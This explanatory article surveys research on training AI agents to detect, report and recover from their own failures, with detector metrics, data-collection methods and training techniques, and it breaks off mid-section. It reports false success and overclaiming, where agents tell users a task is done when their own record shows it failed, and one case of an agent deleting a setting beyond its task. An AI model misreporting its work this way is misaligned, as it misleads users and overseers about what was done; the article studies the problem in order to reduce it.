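# Training AI agents to detect their own failures

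## What it means for an agent to detect its own failure

An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal by choosing actions in an environment and observing the results. The environment can be a phone, a web browser, an airline's booking system or a room with a robot in it. An agent's policy is the part that chooses the next action. In most current systems, the policy is the trained model itself, which bases its choice on the task, the latest observations and the actions so far. A trajectory is the record of every observation and action in one attempt, in order.

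An action fails when it doesn't have its intended effect. An attempt fails when it leaves the environment in a state other than the one the user asked for. Failure detection means recognising either kind of failure from the trajectory. A verifier is any program or model that judges whether an answer, action or attempt is correct. When the same model produces the work and judges it, researchers call this self-verification.

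Suppose a user asks a phone agent to set an alarm for 7:00 a.m. The agent opens the clock app, picks the time and taps Save. A permission prompt appears, and the app won't save the alarm until somebody answers it. The agent's next observation is a screenshot with the prompt in the middle, but the agent still reports that the alarm is set.

Real agents often make mistakes of this size. In *GUI-Reflection*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a model to operate phone apps from screenshots. One of their examples also involves a clock app, where the task was to switch on every morning alarm. The model tapped the time of the 10:30 alarm instead of the switch, which opened a settings dialog. In this case it recognised the mis-tap, chose Cancel and went back to the list.

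### Four abilities

Four different abilities could have changed how the 7:00 attempt ended:

1. Seeing that an action had no effect. After the tap on Save, the agent compares the new screen with what a successful save would look like, and notices the prompt. This is an action-level check, a judgement on whether one action had its intended effect.
2. Seeing that the task is unfinished. Before it stops, the agent opens the alarm list and looks for an active 7:00 alarm. This is a task-level check, a judgement on whether the whole task is complete.
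3. Saying so. The agent tells the user that there is no alarm, and why.
4. Putting it right. The agent gets the permission, taps Save again and looks again.

These come apart quite easily. If the agent picks 7:00 in the evening by mistake, every tap does what it should and no action-level check will fire, yet the user still has no morning alarm. An agent can also have the permission prompt in its own trajectory and report success anyway. A failed attempt that the agent presents as completed is a false success, and one that it reports as failed or unfinished is an honest failure. False success is not a rarity: Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted 616 cases among 1,730 failed customer-service attempts. (A related fault is the overclaim, a report of work that the agent's own record shows it did not do.)

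A model that detects an error often still can't fix it. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a trained detector flagged 200 calculation steps, of which 178 were wrong. When asked to recheck the flagged steps, the model fixed at most 11.8% of the wrong ones. Similarly, in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), models told only that their answer was wrong fixed it 16.9% of the time, and hints about the suspect passages raised that to just 19.9%. Both results concern written answers. A phone agent may find repair easier, since it can often resolve a permission prompt with one tap, but it can also have more to undo. Wu and colleagues therefore split repair into two skills, undoing the wrong action and making a better-informed second attempt.

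All four abilities differ from avoiding the mistake. An agent that gets the permission before it opens the clock app has nothing to detect. Avoidance raises the share of attempts that succeed, while detection changes what happens in the attempts that still fail. A better policy makes fewer policy-induced errors, which are mistakes that come from the agent's own choices, such as tapping the wrong button. But even a very good policy will run into faults in the environment, such as a server that times out.

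### Measuring a detector

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 attempts at phone tasks, 50 fail, and a check flags the attempts it classifies as failures.

| | Attempts that failed | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Check flags the attempt | 40 | 95 |
| Check stays silent | 10 | 855 |
| Total | 50 | 950 |

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of real failures that the check flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of real successes that it flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of flags that mark real failures. Here it is 40 of 135, or about 30%, so a person who follows up every flag finds nothing wrong in about seven cases out of ten.

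Plain accuracy, the share of all attempts that the check classifies correctly, is 89.5%. A check that never flags anything would score 95%, because it would be right about all 950 successes, even though it would catch no failures. When failures are rare, accuracy mostly measures how a check treats successes. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the score on failures with the score on successes. The first check gets 85% (the average of 80% and 90%), and the one that never flags anything gets 50%, the same as a coin toss.

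A detection rate can mislead when it is reported without a false alarm rate. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) showed three older models their own wrong solutions to maths problems and asked whether the solutions were correct. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its errors and Claude 3 Haiku only 10%. But Li asked only about wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%. When asked to check and fix their work, the two models corrected similar shares of their errors, 27% and 29%. This suggests that a model can correct an error by solving the problem again, without recognising the error.

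Many detectors produce a suspicion score instead of a yes or no, and their users choose the score above which to flag a run. A lower threshold catches more failures but causes more false alarms. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a random failure gets a higher suspicion score than a random success. The table's 50 failures and 950 successes form 47,500 such pairs, so an AUROC of 0.9 would mean that the detector ranks 42,750 of them correctly. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a value below that means that the detector tends to give successes higher suspicion scores than failures.

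AUROC does not depend on how rare failures are. This makes it useful for comparing detectors, but it also means that a detector with a good AUROC can have poor precision. Advani's data contain 8,146 successes and 616 false successes, about 7%. A small text classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. When it flagged the most suspicious tenth of attempts, it caught 72% of the false successes, but half of its flags were wrong. At those rates, its accuracy over the whole set would be about 93%, the same as a check that never flags anything.

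### Three ways to train the ability

Training changes a model's numerical weights so that some outputs become more likely and others less. Training methods differ in what the trainer must supply.

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer pairs each situation with the output the model should produce. In the alarm example, the situation would be the trajectory up to the permission prompt, and the output would be something like "the alarm has not saved, because a permission prompt is open", followed by the right tap. Training makes that output more probable in that situation, and the trainer hopes the model will also respond correctly to prompts it has not seen.

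Preference training only requires the trainer to mark the better of two outputs for the same situation, such as "your alarm is set" and "I could not set the alarm". Training then raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse. This suits reports because it is often easier to tell which of two reports is more truthful than to write the ideal one.

In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model attempts the task many times, a program scores each result, and training makes the choices in the higher-scoring attempts more probable, without anyone writing or ranking answers. For phone tasks, the program can read the phone's own records, as Wu and colleagues' program does, so it can check whether a 7:00 alarm exists regardless of what the agent claims. If the program gives 1 for a working alarm and 0 otherwise, an agent that fails gets 0 whether it admits the failure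 or claims success, so the reward doesn't favour honesty. Training the agent to report honestly requires a reward that also scores its report.

Researchers often chain these methods. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, began by logging 177,700 responses from software tools, 24,510 of them errors, and injected errors of the same kinds into their training environments. When an attempt went wrong, they rewound the environment to just before the first wrong turn, gave the model a written hint about how to recover, and let it continue. They kept only the continuations that completed the task, deleted the hint, and fine-tuned the model on what remained, so that it would learn to recover unprompted. Reinforcement learning followed. The model ran each task several times, mostly in clean conditions and sometimes with injected errors, and each attempt's reward counted relative to the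 average of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training made attempts with a positive advantage more probable. Another signal compared the probability of each word in the model's output with and without the hint. Because the filter and the reward both depend on whether the task got done, this method targets recovery much more directly than honest reporting.

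### Why not simply ask the model to check its work?

Prompting requires far fewer resources than training, and researchers tried it first. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had an agent write a short reflection after each failed attempt and keep it in memory for the next one, without changing its weights. On AlfWorld, a set of text-based simulated household tasks, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over repeated trials. In the most common error it overcame, the agent believed it held an object it had never picked up and went on acting for many steps, which closely resembles the alarm case.

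In that result, however, a hand-written rule detected the failures. It triggered a reflection when the agent had repeated an action and gotten the same response more than three times, or had taken more than 30 actions. Shinn and colleagues removed such outside help in a test on 50 hard programming problems. The plain model solved 60%. With reflection and self-written tests that it could run, it solved 68%. With reflection but no tests, it solved only 52%, because it could not identify which programs were already correct and broke some of them.

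In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to review and revise its answers to school maths problems. After two rounds, its accuracy had fallen from 95.5% to 89.0%. Accuracy rose to 97.5% when they used the true answers to stop the revisions as soon as the model was right, but the model then didn't have to detect its own errors. They traced the gains that Reflexion had reported on reasoning questions to the same kind of help.

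The unqualified "cannot" in that title no longer holds. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five newer models review their answers, again without outside feedback, and pooled results improved on every benchmark. The gain was largest on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, where the review removed about 66% of the errors. Results elsewhere were less consistent. On one set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell slightly.

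An agent is in some ways better placed to detect its own failures than a model reviewing its own maths, because its environment provides evidence, such as a permission prompt on the screen. But a prompted review gives that evidence to the same policy that has just misread it. Dong and colleagues cite this as a reason to train, noting that a policy that has accepted a well-formed but wrong tool result rarely contradicts it afterwards.

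There is also evidence that ordinary training makes models less likely to notice failures. Wu and colleagues showed models two consecutive phone screens and a stated purpose, and asked whether the action between the screens had achieved it. The general model they started from caught 51% of the failures, with a false alarm rate of 26%. After the usual training on phone screens, it caught 22%, with 6% false alarms. Balanced accuracy fell only from 63% to 58%, so the model had mostly become more inclined to answer that the action had worked, rather than worse at telling success from failure. Adding examples of action checking to the training raised the detection rate to 94%, with 18% false alarms and a balanced accuracy of 88%. The failures were somewhat artificial, because the researchers created them by pairing screens with the purpose of a different action.

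*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 open models, none of them trained for long reasoning, on identical errors placed either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier output. The models reached the right answer less often when the error was in their own output, with an average shortfall of 64.5%. Tsui points to the training data as an explanation. The typical example in common fine-tuning sets contains no word such as "Wait" or "However" that would mark a correction, and training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors cut the shortfall by 76%.

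The best argument for prompting comes from the same experiments, where adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the shortfall by 89% without any training. Neither figure justifies much optimism, because both come from planted errors, which are easier to catch than natural ones. When Tsui showed models errors they had actually made and missed, presented as someone else's, they caught only 4% to 11%. A gain from training also may not mean that the model has learned to find errors. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) raises the possibility that fine-tuned models only learn to keep the answers they are confident in and switch the others. A phone agent that did this would recheck the alarm when it was unsure of its taps but miss the permission prompt whenever it was confident.

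## How failure examples are collected and labelled

Tsui's experiments showed that models catch planted errors more easily than their own, so the value of a training set depends on where its failures come from. Agents fail often enough to supply examples. Ding (2026) estimates in *AgentHER* that standard training pipelines discard 60–75% of collected attempts because the agent failed. But these attempts need work before they are useful as failure examples. The trainer knows that an attempt failed but not which action caused the failure, and the attempt may repeat a mistake that the training set already covers many times.

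There are four main routes to failure examples:

| Route | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the agent's own failed attempts | Tasks, and a check on the outcome | Real failures, with the wrong step unmarked |
| Inject a fault | A working attempt or environment, and a list of faults | A failure at a known step, of a kind the designers thought of |
| Change the stated goal | A correct action and a different goal | An action that no longer matches its goal |
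| Branch from a fragile point | A successful attempt that the system can replay | A new failure that begins with correct steps |

The agent's own failures are the most realistic examples, but their labels are the least informative. If an agent is asked to set a 7:00 alarm and the phone's records show no such alarm afterwards, the trainer can mark the attempt as failed, but any of a dozen taps could have been the mistake.

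When trainers inject a fault, they know exactly where the error is. Dong and colleagues, for example, inserted tool errors into their training environments. This method suits faults in the environment, since a server time-out looks much the same whether a researcher or a real outage caused it. It suits policy-induced errors less well, because the designer has to guess how an agent would go wrong. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested StepFinder, a classifier trained on deliberately corrupted attempts. It found the step responsible in 15.9% of short real failures, compared with 12.1% for a random pick. However, they had replaced StepFinder's original text encoder, which may have lowered its accuracy.

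Successful attempts can be turned into failure examples by changing the stated goal, which requires no new attempts. Wu and colleagues did this by pairing phone screens with the purpose of a different action. For example, a tap that correctly opened the clock app becomes a failure if its stated purpose is changed to opening the calendar. This method can produce any number of labelled failures, but they rarely show the effects of a real mistake, such as a half-filled form, because the screens come from actions that worked.

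Ding's system, AgentHER, turns failed attempts into successful examples by changing the goal. Suppose an agent has to find a supplier below a price cap, compares seven of them and identifies one just above the cap. It has failed that task, but it would have succeeded if the task had been to compare the seven suppliers. AgentHER first discards attempts with serious faults, such as invented observations. It then lists what each remaining attempt achieved, and a language model writes a new request that those achievements would satisfy. A second model normally has to approve the match before the request and the attempt are added to the training data. Together, the filter and the second model cut the share of wrong labels from 5.9% to 2.9%. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, models trained with the relabelled attempts did 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points better than models trained on successes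 alone. Relabelling 3,000 failures cost $2.98.

Those gains are in task success, and there is little reason to expect the method to help agents detect failures. It turns failures into extra demonstrations of success, so most of its output contains nothing marked as a failure. The exception is its preference-training format, which pairs each attempt with both the new goal and the one it missed. *GUI-ReWalk* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does something similar during collection. When an attempt stalls, a language model revises the goal and the attempt continues.

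### Finding the step that went wrong

A program that inspects the final state gives the most dependable label, but someone has to write one for every task, and the label covers only the attempt as a whole. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) needed labels for 20,000 varied desktop tasks and considered such programs infeasible, so they used language models as judges. Their judge lists the milestones a task requires, summarises what changed between consecutive screenshots, and decides whether the attempt succeeded. It agreed with human experts 90% of the time, but high agreement is easier to reach when most attempts fail, as they do on these tasks. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is less inflated by easy cases, was about 77%.

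Models can also judge single actions quite well if they have evidence from before and after the action. Bu and colleagues' critic agreed with humans on 90.6% of steps. But an action can do exactly what the agent intended and still make the attempt fail. Most steps in a failed attempt may also be fine, so if a trainer labels every tap in a failed attempt to set an alarm as wrong, the model learns that opening the clock app was a mistake.

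In failure attribution, researchers search for the step that caused a failure. They usually look for the decisive error, the earliest step that introduces the mistake behind the eventual failure. This step is often easy to miss. In one example from Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, a team of agents had to find the price of mailing a DVD to Colombia with three carriers. At step 8, the browsing agent ignored an instruction to look up DHL, clicked on a FedEx rate tool and returned an empty form. The coordinating agent recorded FedEx as done, and every later turn relied on that record. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call the general problem downstream contamination, in which later steps inherit the mistake and the resulting error messages and failed retries can be more noticeable than their cause.

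Human annotators can trace such a chain, but Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, estimate that a single attempt can take an expert hours. They labelled 88 failures themselves, which required judgement calls. For example, they treated a fruitless web search as legitimate exploration the first time, but as an error if the agent repeated the same query after the same result. They also rejected a common test for the decisive error, whether correcting that step alone would have rescued the attempt, because annotators usually can't rerun the attempt to check and several mistakes may have contributed. Instead, they marked every faulty step that contributed to the failure and that the agent never corrected. Two careful teams could therefore label different steps in the same attempt.

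Language models are much faster than people at picking the decisive step in a failure, but not very accurate. The table gives the share of attempts in which each method picked the right step when Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested them on Who&When, a benchmark of failures by teams of agents.

| Method | Short attempts (at most 10 steps) | Long attempts (52 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 12.1% | 5.1% |
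| GPT-5, reading the whole attempt at once | 18.5% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5 in ErrorProbe, a multi-stage procedure | 49.2% | 16.1% |
| StepFinder, trained on corrupted attempts | 15.9% | 13.3% |
| OAT, trained on successful attempts only | 16.7% | 10.1% |
| SOAP, built from failures without step labels | 47.6% | 34.5% |

SOAP, the method that Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues propose, starts from attempts known only to have failed. An open model reads each attempt, and its internal activations, averaged over the words of a step, give a vector for that step. A standard matrix technique, singular value decomposition, then finds the main directions in this collection of vectors. Because most steps are ordinary even in failed attempts, these directions mostly describe ordinary behaviour. SOAP selects a band of them and treats a step as suspicious if its vector has little in common with that band:

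base score = 1 / (mean squared projection onto the band + a tiny constant)

Next, it corrects for downstream contamination. The model's attention weights indicate how strongly each later step draws on each earlier one, so SOAP passes suspicion back along those links:

final score = base score + γ × (attention-weighted average of later base scores)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. In the DVD example, the steps that relied on the false FedEx entry would increase suspicion of the step that produced the entry. The correction raised accuracy on the short attempts from 39.2% to 47.6%, but added less than three points on each of the other four datasets.

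SOAP uses some step labels. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used a labelled fifth of each dataset to choose the band, γ and other settings. An ordinary classifier trained on the same labels came close to SOAP on the short attempts, with 43.9%, but reached only 20.7% on the long ones. The test sets contain just 63 short and 29 long attempts, so differences of a few points mean little.

OAT, Yeh and colleagues' method, uses no failures in training. A small neural network learns from about 100 successful attempts how step vectors normally develop from start to end. In a failed attempt, a step's suspicion score is the squared distance between its actual vector and the one the network predicts. The threshold for this score doesn't require labelled failures either, because Yeh and colleagues set it so that about 20% of the steps in held-out successes would exceed it.

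OAT separated faulty from sound steps with an AUROC of 0.63 on Yeh and colleagues' own 88 failures, compared with about 0.51 for GPT-4o and GPT-5. This is only slightly better than guessing, and a standard outlier detector that ignored the order of the steps reached 0.59. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that an unusual step need not have caused the failure, and that the step that did may look normal.

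Failed attempts seem to make better reference data than successful ones. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues rebuilt SOAP's reference data from 50 failed or 50 successful runs of a different agent. On the short attempts, accuracy was 42.9% with the failed runs and 38.1% with the successful ones. On the long attempts, there was no difference. None of these methods is accurate enough to produce clean step labels, but they can help a human annotator decide where to look. The three steps SOAP rated most suspicious included the decisive one in 75% of the short attempts.

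### Growing failures from successful attempts

If a trainer can rewind the environment, they can explore what happens after a mistake instead of inferring it from a log. Bu and colleagues built their method, RoTS (Robustness-driven Trajectory Synthesis), on this idea. They first compared existing training data with real failures from 12 agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, and found two gaps.

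One difference between the training sets and agents' real failures is the type of error. The training sets mostly contained mistakes typical of people or low-level slips, such as clicks that missed their target. Agents' real failures often combined a misread screen with a bad plan. In one case, an agent had to install an extension from a file but didn't notice that the extensions panel was already open. It tried to open the panel again, clicked the File menu by mistake, looked there for an install option and eventually abandoned its original plan.

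The other gap is that most errors in the training sets were visible at once, while real errors often became identifiable only several steps later. For example, an agent that skips a necessary setting may get through several more screens before anything looks wrong.

To produce failures that close both gaps, RoTS grows a tree of attempts for each task. Each node is a screen and each branch is an action. The system can return to any node by restoring the starting state and replaying the actions that led there. The algorithm works as follows:

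1. An agent attempts the task four times, and the judge sorts the attempts into successes and failures.
2. Among the successes, the algorithm picks the most fragile screen, returns to it and lets the agent continue from there. If the agent now goes wrong, the tree gains a failure that begins with correct steps.
3. Among the failures, another model compares a failed attempt with neighbouring branches, proposes steps where it went wrong, and writes advice. The system returns to one of these points, and a recovery model continues with the advice.
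4. The algorithm repeats steps 2 and 3 for 32 rounds, which brings the total to 68 attempts per task for each agent.

The choice in step 2 depends on a fragility score:

fragility = (1 − r) + c × √(ln(parent's visits + 1) / (own visits + 1))

To find r, the agent proposes several next actions from the screen, and a critic model judges what share of them is correct. Visits are the number of times the algorithm has already branched from a screen, the parent is the screen just before it, and c is 0.25. The first term favours screens where the agent is likely to go wrong, and the second favours screens the algorithm has rarely branched from.

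Suppose the phone agent once got past the permission prompt and saved the alarm, but only one of the four actions proposed at the prompt is correct. Then r is 0.25. If the algorithm has branched three times from the parent and never from the prompt, the prompt scores 0.75 + 0.29 = 1.04. After three branches from the prompt, its score falls to 0.90. A screen where all four proposals are correct would score only 0.29, even if the algorithm had never branched from it. Step 3 uses the same formula but replaces 1 − r with a priority assigned by the model that proposed the error steps.

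In one tree, an agent had finished changing a computer's language settings and only needed to stop. On a branch from that point, it continued and removed English from the list of languages. The model that reviewed the failure advised restoring English, since removing it was not part of the task, and the recovery model did so.

These trees still contain many bad actions, so Bu and colleagues used critic models to remove wrong steps from both successful and failed attempts. They trained the model only on the reasoning and action of the current step. Earlier mistakes stay in the history, but the model isn't trained to reproduce them. Another model picked out the reflection steps, in which the reasoning identifies an earlier action as wrong and proposes a correction. In one, the agent had typed 5.5 into a field without clearing it, which left 55155.9, and the correct response was to select the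 whole field and type again. The final dataset had 80,000 reflection steps and 720,000 ordinary ones. Generating the attempts took 16 days and cost about $48,100.

### Testing agents on realistic mistakes

Bu and colleagues also built GUI-RobustEval, a benchmark of 1,216 test cases. Experts found the root-cause step in real failed attempts, corrected any unrelated mistakes before it, and sorted the errors into 11 types. Each test case replays an attempt through the mistake and for 0, 1, 3 or 5 further steps, a number called the error depth. The agent being tested then takes over, with the replayed steps as its history.

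The benchmark has two measures. Awareness is the share of cases in which the agent recognises the error in its first thought after taking over. Post-error success is the share in which the agent goes on to complete the task. The table shows post-error success at each depth, with awareness in the last column.

| Agent | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 23.4% | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% | 33.9% |
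| GPT 5.1 with Jedi-7B | 55.8% | 44.2% | 32.2% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1% | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.1% | 38.7% | 30.0% | 25.0% | not reported |
| OpenCUA-32B | 45.5% | 37.2% | 28.6% | 25.9% | 50.3% |
| RoTS-7B | 43.5% | 36.6% | 30.1% | 26.7% | 51.9% |
| RoTS-32B | 49.7% | 41.8% | 36.5% | 33.2% | 58.8% |

Every agent does worse the further back the mistake is. Bu and colleagues suggest that this happens because the environment drifts further from the goal and the history since the mistake misleads the agent. Their paper defines depth 0 in one place as including the mistake and describes it in another as an error-free start, so depth 1 is a safer baseline. Between depths 1 and 5, OpenCUA-32B, an open agent trained on human demonstrations, loses 30% of its post-error success, and RoTS-32B loses 21%.

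An agent can recover from errors more often without noticing more of them. GPT 5.1 noticed about a third of the errors both on its own and when paired with Jedi-7B, a model that locates the right place to click, but it completed more than twice as many tasks at every depth with Jedi-7B. Recovery also varied by type of error. Averaged across the agents tested, post-error success was 45% for typing errors, 13% when the agent had worked on the wrong file or cell range, and 11% when it had failed to stop at the right time. RoTS-32B scored 6 to 11 points above the average for every type of error.

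The RoTS models had the highest awareness among the open models with a reported score, but there are several reasons for caution:

- Bu and colleagues report no false alarm rate, so an agent that doubted every action would also score well. They do describe one false alarm, in which their model took a half-loaded shop page for the wrong page and needlessly went back twice.
- Qwen3-VL-Plus, which has higher awareness than either RoTS model, wrote the recovery advice and rewrote the reasoning in the training data. Some of the gain may therefore come from imitating a stronger model rather than from the failures themselves.
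- The same model judged awareness. It agreed with humans at least 96% of the time on three agents, but neither RoTS model was among them.
- Many test cases give an agent a mistake that a different agent made. If Tsui's results carry over, agents would notice fewer of their own mistakes than these scores imply.

A controlled comparison gives clearer evidence that the tree search helps. Bu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples from each version of the method. Awareness was 19.9% with plain repeated attempts. It rose to 22.5% with branching from fragile points, 28.3% with branching to recover from failures, and 32.1% with both. Carrying failures through to a recovery therefore helped more than finding extra failures.

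### Matching the agent's mistakes and balancing the classes

A detector only has to handle the situations its agent gets into, and these differ from the ones people get into. One agent in the RoTS data typed a whole sequence of terminal commands into a file search box, which few people would do. Bu and colleagues measured the effect of this difference by varying the contents of a training set of 100,000 examples. With ordinary steps from human demonstrations, awareness was 15.6%. Replacing a tenth of these steps with examples of people correcting their own mistakes raised awareness to 17.2%, while using corrections of agents' mistakes instead raised it to 26.6%. Post-error success was 11.5% with the corrections of people's mistakes and 19.5% with the corrections of agents' mistakes.

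The delay has to match too. Post-error success was 12.1% when the training data had no reflection steps. Adding recoveries of at most two steps raised it to 15.5%, raising the limit to five steps gave 20.7%, and removing the limit gave 22.1%.

In principle, the best examples come from the current version of the agent. Training changes the agent's policy, so it stops making some mistakes and reaches new situations. A dataset of failures from an earlier version covers errors that have become rare and misses new ones. The experiments with RoTS don't test this directly, because the failures came from three other agents rather than from the model in training. They show that mistakes by similar agents are more useful than mistakes by people. Bu and colleagues leave repeated rounds of collection and training to future work.

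In the long Who&When attempts, only about one step in 52 is the decisive error, so a model trained on that mix can score well by learning that actions almost always work. Training on equal numbers of failures and successes makes the model use the evidence on the screen. Trainers can get a similar effect by giving each rare example more weight, as Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues did for the ordinary classifier they compared with SOAP.

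Balancing also distorts the probabilities that a check reports. By Bayes' rule,

odds of failure = strength of the evidence × (failures / successes)

where the strength of the evidence is how many times more likely it is after a failure than after a success. If a permission prompt is ten times more likely after a failed save, a check trained on balanced data will put the odds of failure at 10 to 1, or 91%. If only 5% of saves really fail, the odds are 10 × 5/95, and the probability is just 34%. The trainer therefore has to reset the threshold on data with a realistic failure rate, or users will get far more false alarms than the scores suggest.

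An even split makes sense for a separate check, but not for the agent's own training, where too many corrections teach it to keep second-guessing itself. Bu and colleagues varied the share of reflection steps in a dataset of fixed size. With no reflection steps, the agent completed 18.5% of OSWorld tasks and solved 8.6% of the tasks in all four runs. With 10%, these figures rose to 21.4% and 14.1%. With 30%, the completion rate fell to 14.8%, lower than with no reflection steps.

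## Training the agent's behaviour on failed runs

Failure examples can train either a separate check or the agent's own policy, but most people who train the policy never use them. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, the agent attempts each task several times, a program tests the results, and only the attempts that pass go into supervised fine-tuning. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ran the open model Qwen2.5-72B ten times on each programming task and kept the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests. Training on these raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, from about 11% to about 20%.

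The method works, but on hard tasks it wastes most of the data. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) note that 61% of attempts failed in SWE-smith, a public collection of roughly 25,000 attempts by agents at programming tasks. Discarding failures also tilts the training set towards easy tasks. In *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 completed only about 35% of the training tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. A smaller agent that learned from those successes, and then from its own, still couldn't complete about half of the tasks GPT-4 had failed. It often bought an unsuitable product when it should have turned to the next page of results or gone back to the search.

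Failed attempts also contain a lot worth imitating. Slinko and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on only 5,000 failed attempts, and it fixed 28.5% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. It fixed 30.9% when trained on 5,000 successful attempts instead, and about 7% without this training. A failed attempt still shows how to search a code base, edit a file and run tests, so an agent can benefit from imitating it without learning anything about failure.

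### Marking each attempt as successful or failed

When a model is trained on failed attempts, the trainer can label them as failures. In *Learning From Failure*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) did this with a method they call negative-aware training (NAT). They had GPT-3.5 attempt school maths problems with a calculator, then added an instruction to each problem, to give a correct solution if the attempt had reached the right answer and an incorrect one if it had not. They then fine-tuned Llama-2 models on all the attempts. When the trained model is used, the prompt always includes the instruction to give a correct solution.

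The table shows the average share of problems solved on four test sets. The models in the last two columns were trained on 10,000 failed attempts as well as the successes.

| Model and number of successes | Successes only | Failures added without labels | Failures added with labels (NAT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 2,000 successes | 55.9% | 63.4% | 64.6% |
| 7B, 5,000 successes | 64.2% | 65.0% | 67.4% |
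| 13B, 2,000 successes | 65.2% | 66.5% | 67.7% |
| 13B, 5,000 successes | 70.8% | 69.1% | 71.3% |

The models trained only on successes had less data than the others. In the first row, the baseline learned from 2,000 attempts and the other two models from 12,000. Only the last two columns use the same data, and there the labels added between 1.2 and 2.5 points. Most of the gain in the first row therefore came from having more attempts to imitate. For the larger model with 5,000 successes, adding unlabelled failures lowered the score, and adding labelled ones raised it by only half a point.

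The wording of the labels made little difference. The average score was 63.6% when "correct" and "incorrect" were applied accurately, 63.3% when they were swapped, and 64.0% when they were replaced with two random strings. The labels evidently work by distinguishing two kinds of text, and they don't need to indicate which kind contains mistakes.

The source of the failures mattered a lot. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5's failures with those of a fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, the score in the first row fell to 52.7% and the score in the second to 58.0%, both well below the scores from training on successes alone. This seems to conflict with the RoTS experiments, in which agents' own kinds of mistakes made the best training material. But the RoTS models learned to produce only the correction, while a NAT model learns to produce the whole failed attempt, so it probably benefits from the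 sound reasoning in GPT-3.5's failures and picks up a weaker model's faults when trained on that model's failures.

Models still learn some faults from failed runs, even when the runs are labelled and of good quality. On one of the maths test sets, the 7B model trained on 2,000 successes made errors in 3.6% of its tool calls. Adding unlabelled failures to the training data raised this to 10.5%, and adding labelled ones raised it to 7.9%, although the model solved more problems in both cases.

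### Preferring the successful attempt

Preference training also uses the failed attempt, but pushes the agent away from it. The early evidence is mixed. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *NAT*, the published version of the labelling study, included preference training as a baseline, and its average maths score of 49.6% was slightly below the 51.0% from successes alone. Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, had more success on longer tasks. Their method, Exploration-based Trajectory Optimization (ETO), works as follows:

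1. The trainer fine-tunes the agent on successful attempts by an expert.
2. The agent attempts each training task once. If its score differs from the expert's, the two attempts form a pair, with the higher-scoring one as the preferred attempt.
3. Training makes the preferred attempt more probable relative to the other.
4. The updated agent attempts the tasks again, which produces new pairs.

Step 3 minimises this loss, known as direct preference optimisation:

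loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − log(π(l) / π_ref(l)) ] )

Here w is the better attempt and l is the worse one. π is the probability that the agent in training assigns to an attempt, and π_ref is the probability that a frozen copy of the agent from the start of the round assigns to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the agent stays to the frozen copy.

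Suppose a phone agent saved the 7:00 alarm in one attempt and failed in another because it ignored the permission prompt. At first both ratios are 1, so the bracket is 0, σ gives 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the successful attempt and halves that of the failed one, the bracket becomes log 4, or 1.39. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two ratios, so it also falls if both attempts become less probable, as long as the failed one drops further. Because the loss covers whole attempts, it can make sound steps less probable if they appear only in the failed one. Song and colleagues acknowledge that ETO treats a failed attempt as wrong from the beginning.

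The main tests of ETO used Llama-2 7B in WebShop, AlfWorld and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. Scores are average rewards out of 100, with partial credit in WebShop and ScienceWorld. A baseline trained only on the expert's attempts scored 63.1 in WebShop, 53.0 on new variations of the ScienceWorld tasks and 67.2 on new AlfWorld tasks. ETO scored 67.4, 65.0 and 72.4, while rejection sampling, which added the agent's own successes, scored 63.6, 54.3 and 66.4. All three methods began with the same expert attempts, but the amount of further training data differed.

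Several variations of ETO did harm:

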